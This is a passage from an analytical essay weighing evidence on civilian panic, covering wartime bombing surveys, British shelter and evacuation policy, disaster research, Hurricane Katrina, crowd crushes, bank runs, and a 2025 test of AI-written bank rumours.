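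Mass departure, by contrast, did happen. The survey estimated that more than 8.5 million people left Japan's cities. Plung (2021), in *The Impact of Urban Evacuation in Japan during World War II*, puts the number at more than ten million between February 1944 and August 1945, and reports that Tokyo's population fell from 6.8 million to 2.8 million. That fall of 4 million equals Churchill's highest estimate of how many people would flee London.

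Not all of them fled, since the government sent 446,200 schoolchildren away with their classes and another 800,000 to relatives. It also demolished about 614,000 houses to make firebreaks, which forced more than 3.5 million people out of their homes. In Kyoto, where people expected a heavy attack in March, they filled the streets for days, pulling carts loaded with their possessions. An official called this "a near panic", but the people who loaded carts were evidently still thinking about what they would need.

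Departures and absence from work badly damaged the Japanese war effort. About two in five workers admitted to missing more than fourteen days in 1945 before the surrender. The most common reason they gave was sickness, followed by the need to provide for their families and then by damaged factories, broken transport and lack of materials. Workers with the highest morale seem to have been absent least, but among the rest the investigators found no clear connection between morale and absence. British planners who feared for the power stations would have been right to worry about staffing them under such an attack, even if nobody panicked.

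These interviews need some caution because representatives of an occupying power were questioning a defeated people, and the investigators made allowance for politeness. They also used their sample to estimate 900,000 deaths from bombing, nearly three times the total of about 330,000 that they derived from official Japanese records. The percentages are therefore rough, but the error would have to be very large for 45 per cent running for shelter to be evidence of mass panic.

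Japan also provides something close to a test of holding people in place. Under wartime regulations, people who left their neighbourhoods without permission faced up to a year in prison, even after the government had begun to encourage some evacuation. When American leaflets warned of an attack on Aomori, the residents fled. Neighbourhood associations refused them food rations until they came back, and bombers hit the city hard after most had returned, which shows how such a control could kill people. The survey's investigators judged, without measuring it, that physically restraining people inside the cities would have been even more disruptive than letting them go.

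### The atomic bombs and Janis's review

The survey's strongest statement about panic concerns Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where it describes the reaction to the explosions as "indescribable terror and panic". The shock was sudden, people had little experience of heavy raids, and the destruction exceeded anything British planners had expected from a single attack. If bombing caused mass panic anywhere, it most likely did so in these two cities. But the phrase does not distinguish people who abandoned others from people who fled a burning city in terror, so it does not show how much panic there was by this report's definition.

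The psychologist Irving Janis returned to this evidence in *Air war and emotional stress* (1951), a book for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force. The book covers reactions in the two cities, psychiatric disorders, fear, adaptation and morale under bombing, and proposals for civil defence. It reviewed attacks that had already taken place, so it is not another independent test of the forecast. Its practical purpose was to prepare Americans for atomic war. The historian Ran Zwigenberg argues in *Beyond the “Empire of Trauma”* that such ties to Cold War science led researchers to concentrate on short-term damage and bodily reactions. That emphasis would have made them more likely to miss lasting suffering than a stampede.

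Janis later became associated with what Mawson (2005) calls the "entrapment" theory, that people panic when they believe they are in immediate danger and their escape routes are closing. If the theory is correct, the Blitz was an especially poor test of what would have happened behind a cordon, because Londoners could leave.

### What was refuted, weakened or left untested

The Blitz refuted the claim that bombing on the scale expected in 1924 or 1931 would by itself cause mass panic in London. Officials had that scale in mind when they suggested the cordon. The Blitz also refuted the psychiatrists who expected the first raids to swamp their clinics, since their prediction did not depend on a particular tonnage of bombs.

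The evidence from Germany and Japan weakens the claim that much heavier bombing would cause mass panic. Many Germans and Japanese were terrified, exhausted or willing to surrender, and millions left the cities, but there are few reports of people disregarding everyone else. A weaker form of the claim remains tenable because the investigators seldom asked about such conduct and their own description of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suggests that it occurred there. Churchill's forecast of a mass departure is much better supported, at least for bombing as heavy as Japan's.

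London never suffered the attack described in the most extreme British forecast, in which 3,500 tons of bombs, some filled with gas, fell on the city on the first day of war. The Blitz therefore neither refutes nor supports the belief that Londoners would have panicked under such an attack.

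## Which wartime controls helped and which did harm

Even if planners are right to expect panic, they must show that a control would reduce the harm and that this benefit would outweigh the control's drawbacks. Nobody tried the cordon around London, so it provides no evidence on either point. But fear of panic or weak morale did influence other British government policies. Governments refused to build deep shelters, tried to keep people from sheltering in the Underground, kept their plans secret, and prepared for death and disorder much more thoroughly than for homelessness. Officials had other reasons in every case, so it is hard to say how much fear was to blame for the results.

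### Deep shelters

Titmuss writes in *Argument of Strain* that the government feared encouraging a "deep shelter mentality" and did not want a lot of "timorous troglodytes". *The psychology of protecting the UK public against external threat* (Jones, 2020) explains that the government expected people who felt safe only underground to be shaken by the destruction they saw whenever they came up. They would become unwilling to take risks and spread their anxiety to others, and war production would suffer.

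In December 1938 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of civil defence, told the Commons that he did not want to force much of the population into "a troglodyte existence deep underground". Hansard (1938) shows that he instead proposed small steel garden shelters and stronger basements. These would stop splinters, blast and falling debris, but not a direct hit. He also opposed having people run from home or work to public shelters when the warning sounded, because he expected "panic and confusion" and thought people might die in the struggle to get in. The crush at Bethnal Green later showed that this danger was real.

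When Herbert Morrison, the Labour leader of the London County Council, challenged him on deep tunnels, Anderson objected on practical grounds. He said they would be expensive and slow to build, large crowds would struggle to get in and out, and people who needed such shelters regularly might be better off evacuated. His best argument was speed, since by 20 April 1939, two months after deliveries of the steel shelters began, the government had distributed enough for up to 1,500,000 people.

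In 1939 Anderson announced that bomb-proof shelters for the general public would be "impossible in practice" and "a mistaken policy", though key points and vital services might have them (Hansard (1939)). He was following the report of a conference led by Lord Hailey. Airminded's *Architects of preservation* (2008) highlights another of the report's arguments, that an enemy could disrupt production just by forcing people to take shelter. Anderson denied that finance was the reason, but Jones lists prohibitive cost among the government's motives.

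The argument about production had some merit. In the summer of 1940, factory workers left their machines when the siren sounded and might spend hours in a shelter, and by July this worried the Ministry of Supply. But the remedy was better warning from trained observers, whom factories put on their roofs with authority to overrule the sirens, so that people could work until the last minute and return quickly afterwards.

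The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the best-known case for deep shelters in *A.R.P* (1938), which proposed brick-lined tunnels at least sixty feet down. A seven-foot sewer tunnel cost about £25 a yard and would seat four people per yard, or £6 5s. each. Entrances, ventilation, gas filters, lighting and seats raised this to £11 15s. He estimated that sheltering eight million Londoners would take 1,100 miles of tunnel and cost about £100 million. A committee of architects estimated £11 a head in a report published by the Architects' Journal (1938) with a foreword by Haldane. Anderson's programme allowed £20 million for materials, including steel shelters for ten million people, so those shelters cost at most £2 a head.

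Haldane had seen air raids in Spain. He quoted a newspaper report that fifty aircraft had dropped 450 bombs on Castellón, a city of 70,000, and killed one person. The inhabitants had dug a network of refuges forty feet down. He admitted that the ground in Hull might be too wet for tunnels and the rock in Edinburgh too hard, but he thought London's tunnels could be ready within a year, apart from the gas filters.

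It is hard to say how many lives better shelters would have saved. Suppose that one in seven Londoners, the peak share in public shelters, had been perfectly safe in every raid instead of facing the average risk. London's deaths would have fallen by a seventh, or roughly 4,000 over the whole war. The true number might be lower, because many of these people were already in fairly safe places, or higher, because better shelters might have attracted more people.

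By May 1940 Anderson considered it "quite impracticable" to start on a new policy, whatever its merits (Hansard (1940)). But at the end of October, within two months of the start of the Blitz, the government decided to build deep shelters linked to Underground stations, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Deep Level Shelters in London*. Morrison, now Home Secretary, approved eight of them with 8,000 beds each. Five opened in July 1944, when flying bombs were hitting London, but the number of people using their 40,000 beds barely exceeded 10,000, and Morrison closed two. Jones concludes that the shelter mentality never materialised. Londoners in 1944 had years of wartime experience, so this was not quite the situation that officials had feared in 1938. Still, the government had good practical reasons to supply garden shelters first, but its psychological reasons for refusing to start on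 deep shelters as well were much weaker.

### The tunnels at Ramsgate

Ramsgate, a seaside town in Kent, did dig deep shelters before the bombing. Evening Star's *Ramsgate's Tunnels Saved Hundreds* (1940) describes three and a half miles of tunnels, dug seventy feet down in the chalk at a cost of £60,000. According to Underground Kent's *Ramsgate Tunnels*, the new tunnel could hold 11,000 people, and some caves and a disused railway tunnel could hold another 15,000. If the £60,000 paid for the new tunnel alone, it cost about £5 9s. a head, less than half of Haldane's estimate, though chalk is easy to dig. Bombers hit the town hard on 24 August 1940. Herd (2022), in *'Tunnel Town'*, quotes a *Daily Telegraph* correspondent who thought it "beyond question" that the tunnels had saved hundreds of lives, though this was an impression rather than a count.

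Ramsgate is also the best example of what officials had feared. After raids in late 1940, several hundred people occupied a railway tunnel. Jones reports that the authorities feared these people would spread their anxiety to the surrounding population and had them "forcibly evicted". In *Citizens at war*, a report of a talk by Jones, Rhodes (2015) says that thousands were living there in squalor and that the authorities brought in troops to clear them out. In his own later article, Jones gives the lower number and does not mention soldiers, so the eviction is well supported but the use of troops is not.

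An inquiry found that the people occupying the Ramsgate tunnel had lost faith in official protection. The town was so close to German airfields in France that its sirens sounded only as the bombs fell. Staying in the tunnel was sensible, because a garden shelter is of little use without time to reach it. Better warnings or sanitation would have dealt with the actual problems. Eviction put people in more danger and did nothing to restore their confidence.

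### The Underground in September 1940

The government had already failed once to keep people from sheltering in the Underground. In September 1917, although it had forbidden the use of stations as night shelters, crowds began arriving at 5.30 in the evening without waiting for a warning. A government report concluded that the policy would have to change.

Officials nevertheless planned to keep the stations for traffic in the next war. *Planning Permanent Air Raid Precautions*, an article on architecture and air war, describes a meeting at the Ministry of Transport in July 1939. Lord Ashfield, who ran London's public transport, worried that broken water mains and sewers might flood the tunnels. He tentatively suggested using some stations as shelters and keeping others for trains. Those present thought this unworkable because "a panicked public would not discriminate between refuge and traffic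 stations". The expectation of panic therefore helped defeat this compromise. Spartacus Educational's *Air Raid Precautions* adds that the government feared crowded platforms would hamper troop movements.

When the Blitz began, Londoners bought platform tickets for a penny halfpenny, went down into the Tube stations in the evening and refused to leave until morning. There were too many for the authorities to remove, so the government gave way and then brought in numbered bunks, medical care and food. The following summer the Architects' Journal (1941) credited these shelters with "preventing panic", because people who could not stand the strain alone at home found company there.

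Tube stations were not as safe as the people sheltering in them believed. A bomb killed twenty people sheltering at Marble Arch on 17 September. But the stations offered reasonable protection and a place to sleep to people whose flats had neither a basement nor a garden. The ban on sheltering there probably did little harm, mainly because many people ignored it. If the police had enforced it strictly, they would have sent some of the worst-housed people in London back to the buildings where they were most likely to die.

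### Secrecy

In July 1934 Stanley Baldwin told the Commons that plans for protecting civilians could go no further without more publicity than the government thought wise. The next stage meant talking to local authorities and utility companies. *Preparations* records that by mid-1937 nobody had discussed evacuation with the local authorities. In May 1938 the Home Secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, refused a request for a survey of spare rooms. Anderson's committee on evacuation reported in July, but in mid-September, with war apparently close, Hoare still thought it "not desirable" to publish the report.

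Local authorities therefore improvised, and their schemes clashed. London planned to send East End children to the part of Essex along the Thames estuary, while Essex was arranging to move its own children out of that area. King's School, Canterbury, was leaving for Scotland, and the city council took over the school's buildings for London children. In its own review that November, the government called secrecy a major barrier to planning. Secrecy would have done far more harm if war had come in 1938, but by November the immediate danger had passed, and officials had most of a year to prepare the evacuation of September 1939.

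Fear of panic was only part of the reason for the secrecy. Baldwin did not mention panic, and governments usually keep war plans secret from habit or to deny information to an enemy. But officials had withheld their estimates of property damage partly to avoid alarming people, and they continued to have this motive during the war.

The German missiles of 1944 allow a rough comparison between secrecy and openness. Two weeks after the first V1 flying bomb landed, the Ministry of Information asked for more openness, and the government published drawings of the weapon and its size and weight. Surveys soon found people beginning to adjust. When V2 rockets followed in September, officials argued that the facts might be more frightening than censorship, since no defence existed, and they put out stories about exploding gas mains. Churchill did not confirm that the rockets existed until 10 November,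 by which time observers thought the silence was adding to "the apprehensions of the nervous". Secrecy may not be the only reason for the difference, because the V2 arrived faster than sound and was a more alarming weapon. Bethnal Green provides more direct evidence of harm from secrecy, since the magistrate found that the public's poor knowledge of British rockets had contributed to the crush.

### Rest centres for the homeless

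When war broke out, the health department asked the poor law authorities, which looked after the destitute, to feed and shelter bombed-out people. Titmuss's *The Challenge of London's Homeless* describes how the rest centres, usually in schools, had few blankets, poor sanitation and no first aid equipment, because officials expected people to stay for only a few hours. Officials had also dismissed mobile canteens as an unnecessary extra and told councils not to requisition empty houses in advance.

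Nineteen days after the first great raid on London, the region's rest centres held 25,000 people. Perhaps a third of them could not go home because of unexploded bombs, real or imagined. In one school in Stepney, 200 to 300 people shared seven basins, with no soap or towels, and used ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories, which overflowed during the night.

The casualty forecasts were partly to blame. They led officials to think of a raid mainly in terms of dead and wounded, whereas bombs on a large city made roughly six to eight people homeless for each casualty. But the government also had a forecast of enormous damage to property, and officials could have worked out from it that a great many people would need somewhere to live.

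Titmuss considers the rules about money the most important cause of delay. Each authority had to pay for its own "natives", while the government paid for "refugees" from elsewhere. For nearly five months of the war the Treasury would not let the Ministry of Health lend blankets to rest centres, because natives might use some of them. Even after it relented, officials remembered the argument that blankets might tempt the homeless to stay too long. That argument resembled the worry about deep shelters, although it concerned dependence on public relief more than panic.

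Officials were also slow to learn, for reasons that had little to do with expected panic. During the lighter raids of the summer, half a dozen attacks had each made more than 1,000 people in a town homeless. In July the Ministry's northern office sent in advice, as did the Women's Voluntary Services, which suggested that people would stay in the centres longer than expected. The Ministry did not circulate these reports until 31 August, and then only to its own regional officers.

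### Titmuss's safety valves

Titmuss thinks Londoners stayed steady partly because they had ways to escape or reduce the strain. In *Argument of Strain* he lists voluntary evacuation, shelters, trekking and, perhaps most important, the power of public protest to make the government improve conditions. For most families, the important thing was knowing that they could leave or take cover if things became unbearable. On this view, an evacuation scheme could succeed even as fewer and fewer people used it, and the government was right to give way and let people shelter in the Underground.

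Events in Silvertown, a district hemmed in by the docks, come closest to a test. After four days of bombing, local leaders demanded its complete evacuation. On 11 September the Minister of Health promised transport the next day for anyone who wanted to leave. Only about 2,900 people used it, and many workers began returning to their jobs from rest centres and camps in Epping Forest. This is what one would expect if permission to leave made people more willing to stay.

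The low numbers have other possible explanations. Titmuss himself says the local authorities had been "over fearful", so perhaps most residents had never wanted to go. The minister also warned there would be no second general evacuation, so his offer was a poor example of an exit people could count on. Families wanted to stay together, East Enders disliked moving to unfamiliar districts, and people got used to the raids. Any of these would keep the numbers down whether or not an open exit calmed people.

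The theory is also difficult to refute from figures on how many people used the exits. Heavy use would suggest that people needed them, and light use would suggest that knowing about them was enough. A proper test would need similar towns under similar bombing, some of which people were free to leave and others not. Britain had no such towns, and Titmuss calls his explanation "more or less speculative". But the case for open exits does not depend on the theory, since anyone who slept in a barn outside the city was safer there than at home, whatever the effect on those who stayed.

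### Controls that kept order

Some controls on crowds were useful. After an early raid in the First World War, Frank Briant, who chaired the local poor law board in Lambeth, decided that every shelter needed men to keep order and qualified women to look after women and children. According to *The Organisation in North Lambeth* (1918), 160 people volunteered at his first meeting, and the number soon passed 900. They looked after 18,000 to 20,000 people in 26 shelters. There was about one volunteer for every 20 people, compared with one man for every 95 in the Commissioner's plan of 1937. However, the Lambeth volunteers were unpaid helpers, not soldiers needed elsewhere.

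In September 1940, a committee under Lord Horder inspected London's shelters and found that gross overcrowding was the main problem. As *The Shelter Problem* (1940) explains, the committee wanted to spread people among more shelters, and in the meantime asked for bunks, better ventilation and sanitation, daily medical inspections and paid wardens. Numbered bunks ration space, so people who have one no longer need to race for a place on the platform.

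Evacuation trains needed control too. Stations could take only a limited number of people at once, and the scheme gave priority to children, who travelled in school parties with their teachers. Haldane, who had no patience with official policy, wanted much stricter control of the roads. A few wrecked cars could block a main road, and a traffic jam was an easy target for machine-guns. He would have closed the main roads out of the cities to private cars and reserved them for columns of buses.

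Like a cordon, Haldane's rule would have stopped some people from driving away, but its purpose was to get more people out. Like the wardens and the numbered bunks, it would have been useful even if nobody panicked, because too many cars jam a road even when the drivers are calm. It would have needed enough buses to replace the cars, since without them the police would have been keeping people in the city.

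## What later disasters show about panic

Since the 1950s, sociologists and psychologists have looked for panic in hundreds of floods, fires, earthquakes and terrorist attacks, and found very little. This agrees with the evidence from the Blitz and counts against the second premise of the panic argument, that many ordinary people will panic. But few of these disasters put people in the conditions most likely to cause panic, and crowds sometimes do great harm without panicking.

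### Field studies and survivors

In the 1950s Charles Fritz, a researcher at the University of Chicago, catalogued 144 studies of peacetime disasters. According to Scientific American, he concluded that people in disasters come together and give one another strength. Much of the later fieldwork came from the Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli co-founded. He wrote to the sociologist Lee Clarke that he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies (Clarke 2002, *panic*). This was an expert's recollection, not a count. Clarke says that without a full survey of disasters, nobody has statistical evidence that panic is rare.

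Whether people panic also depends on the kind of disaster. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four conditions that must usually coincide before people panic: they feel about to be trapped in a confined space, their escape routes seem to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Floods and tornadoes seldom meet all four, which may be part of the reason panic is rare in the field studies.

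Fires in crowded buildings are a better test. A fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people in 1977. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, which had three exits, and smoke and fire soon made one unusable. Norris Johnson, who studied the fire, found that people at first lined up calmly at the other two. When the fire reached the room, some screamed and pushed, and some jumped over tables and chairs. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

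Terrorist attacks are closer to what the British planners feared. In 2006 Ben Sheppard and three colleagues reviewed the evidence from five attacks, including the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. They found little sign of panic in how people behaved.

The University of Sussex's *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats* describes how the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues studied the London bombings of July 2005 using accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Most of these people were among strangers, but they queued, shared water and helped one another up, and a few tied tourniquets. Accounts of selfish behaviour were much less common than accounts of help.

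Drury's explanation is that a shared danger makes strangers think of themselves as a group. BPS Research Digest's *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (2009) describes how he and his colleagues tested this by asking 21 survivors of various emergencies about feelings of unity, helping and orderliness. Most of those who had felt strongly united with the crowd reported helping or orderly behaviour, while only a minority of the others did. This is suggestive, but the sample was tiny and both measures came from the same people's memories. Receiving help may well have caused some survivors to feel united with the crowd.

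### Whether panic is rare by definition

A sceptic could object that sociologists find little panic because they define it so narrowly that almost nothing counts. If people panic only when they abandon their own children, panic will be rare. Clarke is open to this objection when he points out that nobody at the Supper Club picked up a chair and hit the people in front. That standard is too strict, because a man who shoves his way into a blocked doorway without caring whom he crushes is also panicking.

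Many disaster researchers would rather drop the word "panic". They argue that nobody can say whether a frightened person overreacted without deciding what that person should have done given how little they knew, so it is better to count what people did.

The University of Sussex team counted false alarms in Britain in which people mistook a harmless noise or a fight for a terrorist attack, and found 126 between 2010 and 2019. They found records of groups of people running in only 26 of these, and fewer than half of those 26 involved pushing, trampling or similar behaviour. Even if all such behaviour counts as panic, panic occurred in at most 12 of the 126 incidents, or just under 10 per cent. Running injured 19 people in all, 16 of them in one false alarm on Oxford Street in London in November 2017. The researchers interviewed 39 people from that incident, 20 of whom had run.

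These figures depend on what reporters and cameras recorded, and they are a poor guide to the worst case. In June 2017 a crowd in Turin fled when people mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots. Three people died and more than a thousand were injured. That one event did far more harm than all the British false alarms put together, so the rarity of panic does not by itself show that the expected harm is small.

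Survivors' accounts also have weaknesses. They can understate panic, because people who died can't report being pushed and survivors who pushed others have good reason not to mention it. Accounts can also exaggerate panic, since people often use the word when they mean fear. After an American Airlines jet crashed and caught fire at Little Rock in 1999, one passenger told investigators that "panic set in". He then described helping to pull open a hole in the fuselage and letting a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him.

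News reports can describe panic that never happened. In the 1970s a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear power station. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later wrote that people had fled. Quarantelli describes a survey that found fewer than 10 per cent of listeners had believed the story at all. Fewer than 1 per cent had reacted in any way, and nobody had fled.

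Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology*, concedes that evidence based on self-reports and researchers' own judgements was too weak to refute the idea of panic completely. He thinks video from security cameras and phones has now refuted it. He cites a review he co-wrote, in which the most common responses to emergencies were helping others, seeking shelter or information, and moving together. Expressions of fear or panic were extremely rare by comparison. However, the review was still unpublished when Levine called it conclusive, and cameras cover stations and shopping streets much better than smoke-filled rooms. Even so, survivors' accounts and video footage both suggest that panic is rare, and it would be odd if both were misleading in the same way.

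People who don't panic don't necessarily help one another. *Visitor responses to emergency evacuation*, a 2025 study of the bazaar in Tabriz, Iran, put the prevalence of cooperative behaviour at only 8.4 per cent, though it also found no general tendency to compete. The researchers suggest that visitors saw one another as strangers. Drury's account of the London bombings may therefore apply better to people who have been through a danger together than to crowds in general.

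### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal for ten hours or more. Traffic lights and most petrol stations stopped working, and mobile phone networks failed in many places. Some people at first suspected a cyberattack.

Spain's official polling body, CIS, surveyed residents within days of the 2025 blackout. Its *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025) reports that 78 per cent had not been afraid. The 88.2 per cent in the title rated the behaviour of their neighbours and the people they met as good or very good, while 3.8 per cent rated it as bad or very bad. People were much less satisfied with the government, and 59.6 per cent thought it had given too little information. González del Pozo (2025) analysed data from a survey of this kind and found more fear among young adults, women and the unemployed.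 People who felt well informed tended to be less affected emotionally, though calm people may have wanted less information.

A Portuguese complaints website surveyed about 3,000 people, and 84 per cent named the lack of communications as the main difficulty during the blackout (The Portugal News, 2025). The respondents were not a random sample, but doctors also saw communications fail. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackout in Spain* that no Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a power cut. Emergency calls failed to connect in some areas, and at least one person died when a home ventilator stopped. They attribute the harm to failed equipment and poor preparation, and do not report mass panic.

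The blackout is weak evidence of how people behave in mortal danger, because it happened on a spring day, almost nobody was in immediate peril, and 46.2 per cent of Spaniards said it had affected them little or not at all. But it is a good example of the kind of breakdown officials worry about, since most of two countries lost power and much of their communications without warning.

Monzón (2025) reports a survey for a campaign coalition in which 70 per cent of Spaniards said they had believed at least one false account of its cause. These accounts gave people something to blame but no particular reason to flee, so they do not show that a rumour of imminent danger would be equally harmless.

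### Elite panic and Hurricane Katrina

If the public so rarely panics, fear of panic may be more dangerous than panic itself. This is the idea behind the term "elite panic". Rebecca Solnit, who wrote a popular history of disasters, attributes the term to Clarke and his colleague Caron Chess in an interview quoted in *Elite Panic* (Schneier, 2013). *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) proposes three relationships: elites may fear public panic, cause panic, or panic themselves.

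Fear of public panic is easy to document. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the power company's representatives did not tell even government officials how serious things were. According to Clarke, they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". The false alarm on Oxford Street shows how officials can spread alarm. The police announced on Twitter that they were responding as if the incident were terrorist-related, and one person sheltering in a department store mistook the armed officers bursting in for terrorists.

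The standard example of elite panic is New Orleans in 2005. Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city at the end of August and left tens of thousands of people stranded in the Superdome, a sports stadium, and in the convention centre. Within days the news was full of reports of murders, rapes and sniper fire. The mayor and the police chief repeated some of these stories on television, including one about the rape of babies.

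Officials acted on such reports. On 31 August the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looters. The governor of Louisiana warned that the troops she was sending knew how to shoot and kill. On 1 September police from the suburb of Gretna and neighbouring forces closed a bridge over the Mississippi to people trying to walk out of the city, and fired over their heads. The closure closely resembled the harsher version of the cordon that British officials had considered in 1931, and it kept people in a flooded city with little food or water. On 4 September New Orleans police shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two, and then tried to cover it up.

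Later that month reporters from the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* checked the stories of mass killing. Workers had recovered six bodies from the Superdome and four from the convention centre, and only one of the ten people appeared to have been murdered. The massacre that officials and reporters had described did not happen. Looting was widespread, and not all of it was for food and water. The number of rapes may never be known, because victims had hardly anyone to report them to.

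Katrina shows that false beliefs about the public can lead officials to do serious harm. It is less clear that the officials were panicking. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney's signs of elite panic, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Elite panic*, include fear of the poor and of minorities, an obsession with looting, and a willingness to use deadly force. A calm official with bad information and strong prejudices could show all of these. If sociologists require proof of reckless, fear-driven conduct before they say that a crowd panicked, they should require the same proof for officials. Also, the officials' main fear in New Orleans was crime, not public panic.

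The evidence for elite panic is also selective, because writers on the subject mostly choose disasters that officials handled badly. Nobody seems to have drawn a sample of disasters, recorded what officials expected of the public, and compared the results, so we do not know how often fear of disorder leads to harmful controls and how often it leads to sensible ones, such as stewards at a station. Clarke and Chess themselves call their argument "evocative, not definitive". The concept is a good reason to check officials' claims about the public, but we can't use it to conclude in advance that a particular control is a mistake.

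### How crowds crush people

Crushes usually happen because too many people are in too small a space, although people blame panic for them more often than for any other kind of disaster. At a density of about seven people per square metre, people can no longer choose where to move. Pressure builds from behind, and those at the front can suffocate while still standing.

People at the back of a crowd usually don't know that people ahead of them are being hurt. In December 1979, about 8,000 people were waiting outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. After the doors opened, about 25 of them fell, and 11 people died. Witnesses told Johnson that people nearby had formed a barrier to protect those on the ground, but the push from behind was too strong. Clarke concludes that the crowd trampled them because people didn't know what was happening, not because they panicked.

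Danger can have the same effect when everybody heads for one door. At the Station nightclub in Rhode Island in 2003, a local television cameraman filmed the start of a fire that killed 100 people. *Efficient Egress of Escaping Ants Stressed with Temperature*, a paper on how crowds leave through narrow exits, describes what the film shows. People who noticed the danger walked straight towards the main entrance. This was reasonable for each of them, but the door was too narrow for them all, and they had blocked it completely one minute and 35 seconds after the fire started.

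Not everyone accepts this account. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and panic escape*, a recent paper on the physics of crowds, still treats mass panic as a standard phenomenon and describes the 2022 Halloween crush in Seoul, which killed 159 people in a narrow alley, as panic-induced. But people began calling the police about dangerous crowding more than three hours before the crush, which suggests that the alley was too full before anybody panicked. The Sussex team has also re-examined the witness statements from Bethnal Green and, contrary to the magistrate's finding in 1943, thinks the evidence that the crowd's flight caused the fatal collapse is "weak at best".

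Officials can make a crush much worse. At a football stadium in Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked, and about 130 people died. Some people may well have panicked, but unlocking the exits would have helped more than any attempt to keep them calm.

### Unharmed people at hospitals

On 20 March 1995 members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on five trains in the Tokyo underground. About 5,500 people sought medical care. In the talk that Rhodes reported, Edgar Jones said that people who sought care outnumbered those who needed it by 450 to one, which he took to suggest a level of panic.

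The ratio is almost certainly a mistake. It seems to compare patients with deaths, since 5,500 patients divided by the 12 people who died in the immediate aftermath is about 458. Doctors found clear signs of poisoning in roughly 1,000 people, so the true ratio is between five and six patients for each person with clear signs of poisoning.

It also isn't obvious that the other 4,500 were panicking. Sarin has no colour or smell, and a passenger leaving a poisoned train cannot easily tell whether a headache is the first symptom, so a careful person would go to a hospital. Hospitals still have a serious problem, because they must find the poisoned patients among four or five times as many others. The psychiatrists of 1938 were therefore right that an attack could bring in several unharmed people for every injured one, at least if the weapon is invisible. But the unharmed people mostly needed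 an examination and some information rather than a psychiatric hospital.

Precautions can be dangerous too. Jones's other example was the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991. He said that six of the eight people who died had suffocated because they misused their gas masks. Fear may have made them clumsy, but some of the victims had medical training, and even a calm person can suffocate in a badly designed or unfamiliar mask.

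### Bank runs and hoarding

A bank run can destroy a sound bank without anybody panicking. Suppose 100 people have each deposited £100. The bank has £2,000 in cash, and loans that will repay £9,000 in a year. It can then pay everybody and have £1,000 left. But if it has to sell the loans today, they will fetch only £5,000.

If 20 people want their money now, the bank pays them out of its cash. After that it must sell loans, and every £1 it raises costs it £1.80 in later repayments. If $W$ people withdraw, where $W$ is at least 20, the others can get their money in full only if

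$$9{,}000 - 1.8\,(100W - 2{,}000) \ge 100\,(100 - W).$$

This holds as long as $W$ is no more than 32. A depositor who expects 33 or more other people to withdraw should withdraw too. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can raise only £7,000, so the first 70 people in the queue get all their money and the last 30 get nothing. If everyone expects everyone else to wait, nobody has a reason to withdraw and the bank survives. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the classic model of this kind in 1983.

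The depositors in this example are thinking carefully about the likely results of their actions, which is the opposite of panic. Telling them to keep calm would not help, because a calm person who sees the queue forming ought to join it. Deposit insurance gives them little reason to queue, because they will get their money back anyway.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, failed in much this way. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to ask for about $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. Together these sums were more than four-fifths of its deposits. Insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and about 94 per cent of deposits were above that limit, so a company that kept next month's wages there had good reason to move them.

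The bank was less sound than the one in the example. Its unrecognised losses on other securities were nearly as large as its capital, so some customers may have been withdrawing their money from a bank in real trouble. Either way, they were behaving sensibly. On 12 March the government guaranteed all the deposits.

Hoarding works similarly. People who expect the shops to be empty tomorrow have reason to go today, and if enough of them do, the shops will be empty. In *Panic buying hits Spain after power outage and ahead of Labour Day*, Williamson reports that the shelves of her local supermarket were bare after the Iberian blackout, even though the power was back. Some of those shoppers may have had good reason to restock, since 41.6 per cent of Spaniards told CIS that they had lacked something at home during the blackout. Others may have been shopping for the coming public holiday.

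### Rumours written by AI

Someone who wanted to start a bank run could use an AI system to write the rumours. In February 2025 Say No to Disinfo, a British research group, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a test of this. They used AI to write false posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, and showed the posts to 500 British bank customers. A third said they were extremely likely to move their money as a result, and another 27 per cent somewhat likely. The researchers combined these answers with estimates of advertising costs, audience size and average deposits, and concluded that £10 of social media advertising might move up to £1 million.

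This is evidence about what people say they would do, and they may not do it. The £1 million also looks too high. If £10 buys 2,000 views, reaching that sum would take an average transfer of £500 per view, or £5,000 from one viewer in ten. Most people scroll past advertisements. Few people acted on the Swedish broadcast even though the alarming story reached them as news, although moving money with a phone takes much less effort than fleeing a radioactive cloud.

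The test also doesn't show how much AI adds. To find out, researchers would need to compare the AI's posts with human-written rumours and, ideally, measure real transfers. AI might matter mainly because it can produce many versions of a rumour cheaply and make it seem to come from many places at once.

Still, a rumour can be dangerous without convincing most depositors. In the example above, once 33 of the 100 depositors withdraw, the others are worse off for waiting. A customer who knows the story is false still has reason to withdraw if she thinks a third of the others believe it. Most customers in the British test would have had no such reason, because deposit insurance then covered £85,000 per person at each bank. Companies with millions in an account would not have had that protection.

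## The reasons given for restricting powerful AI models

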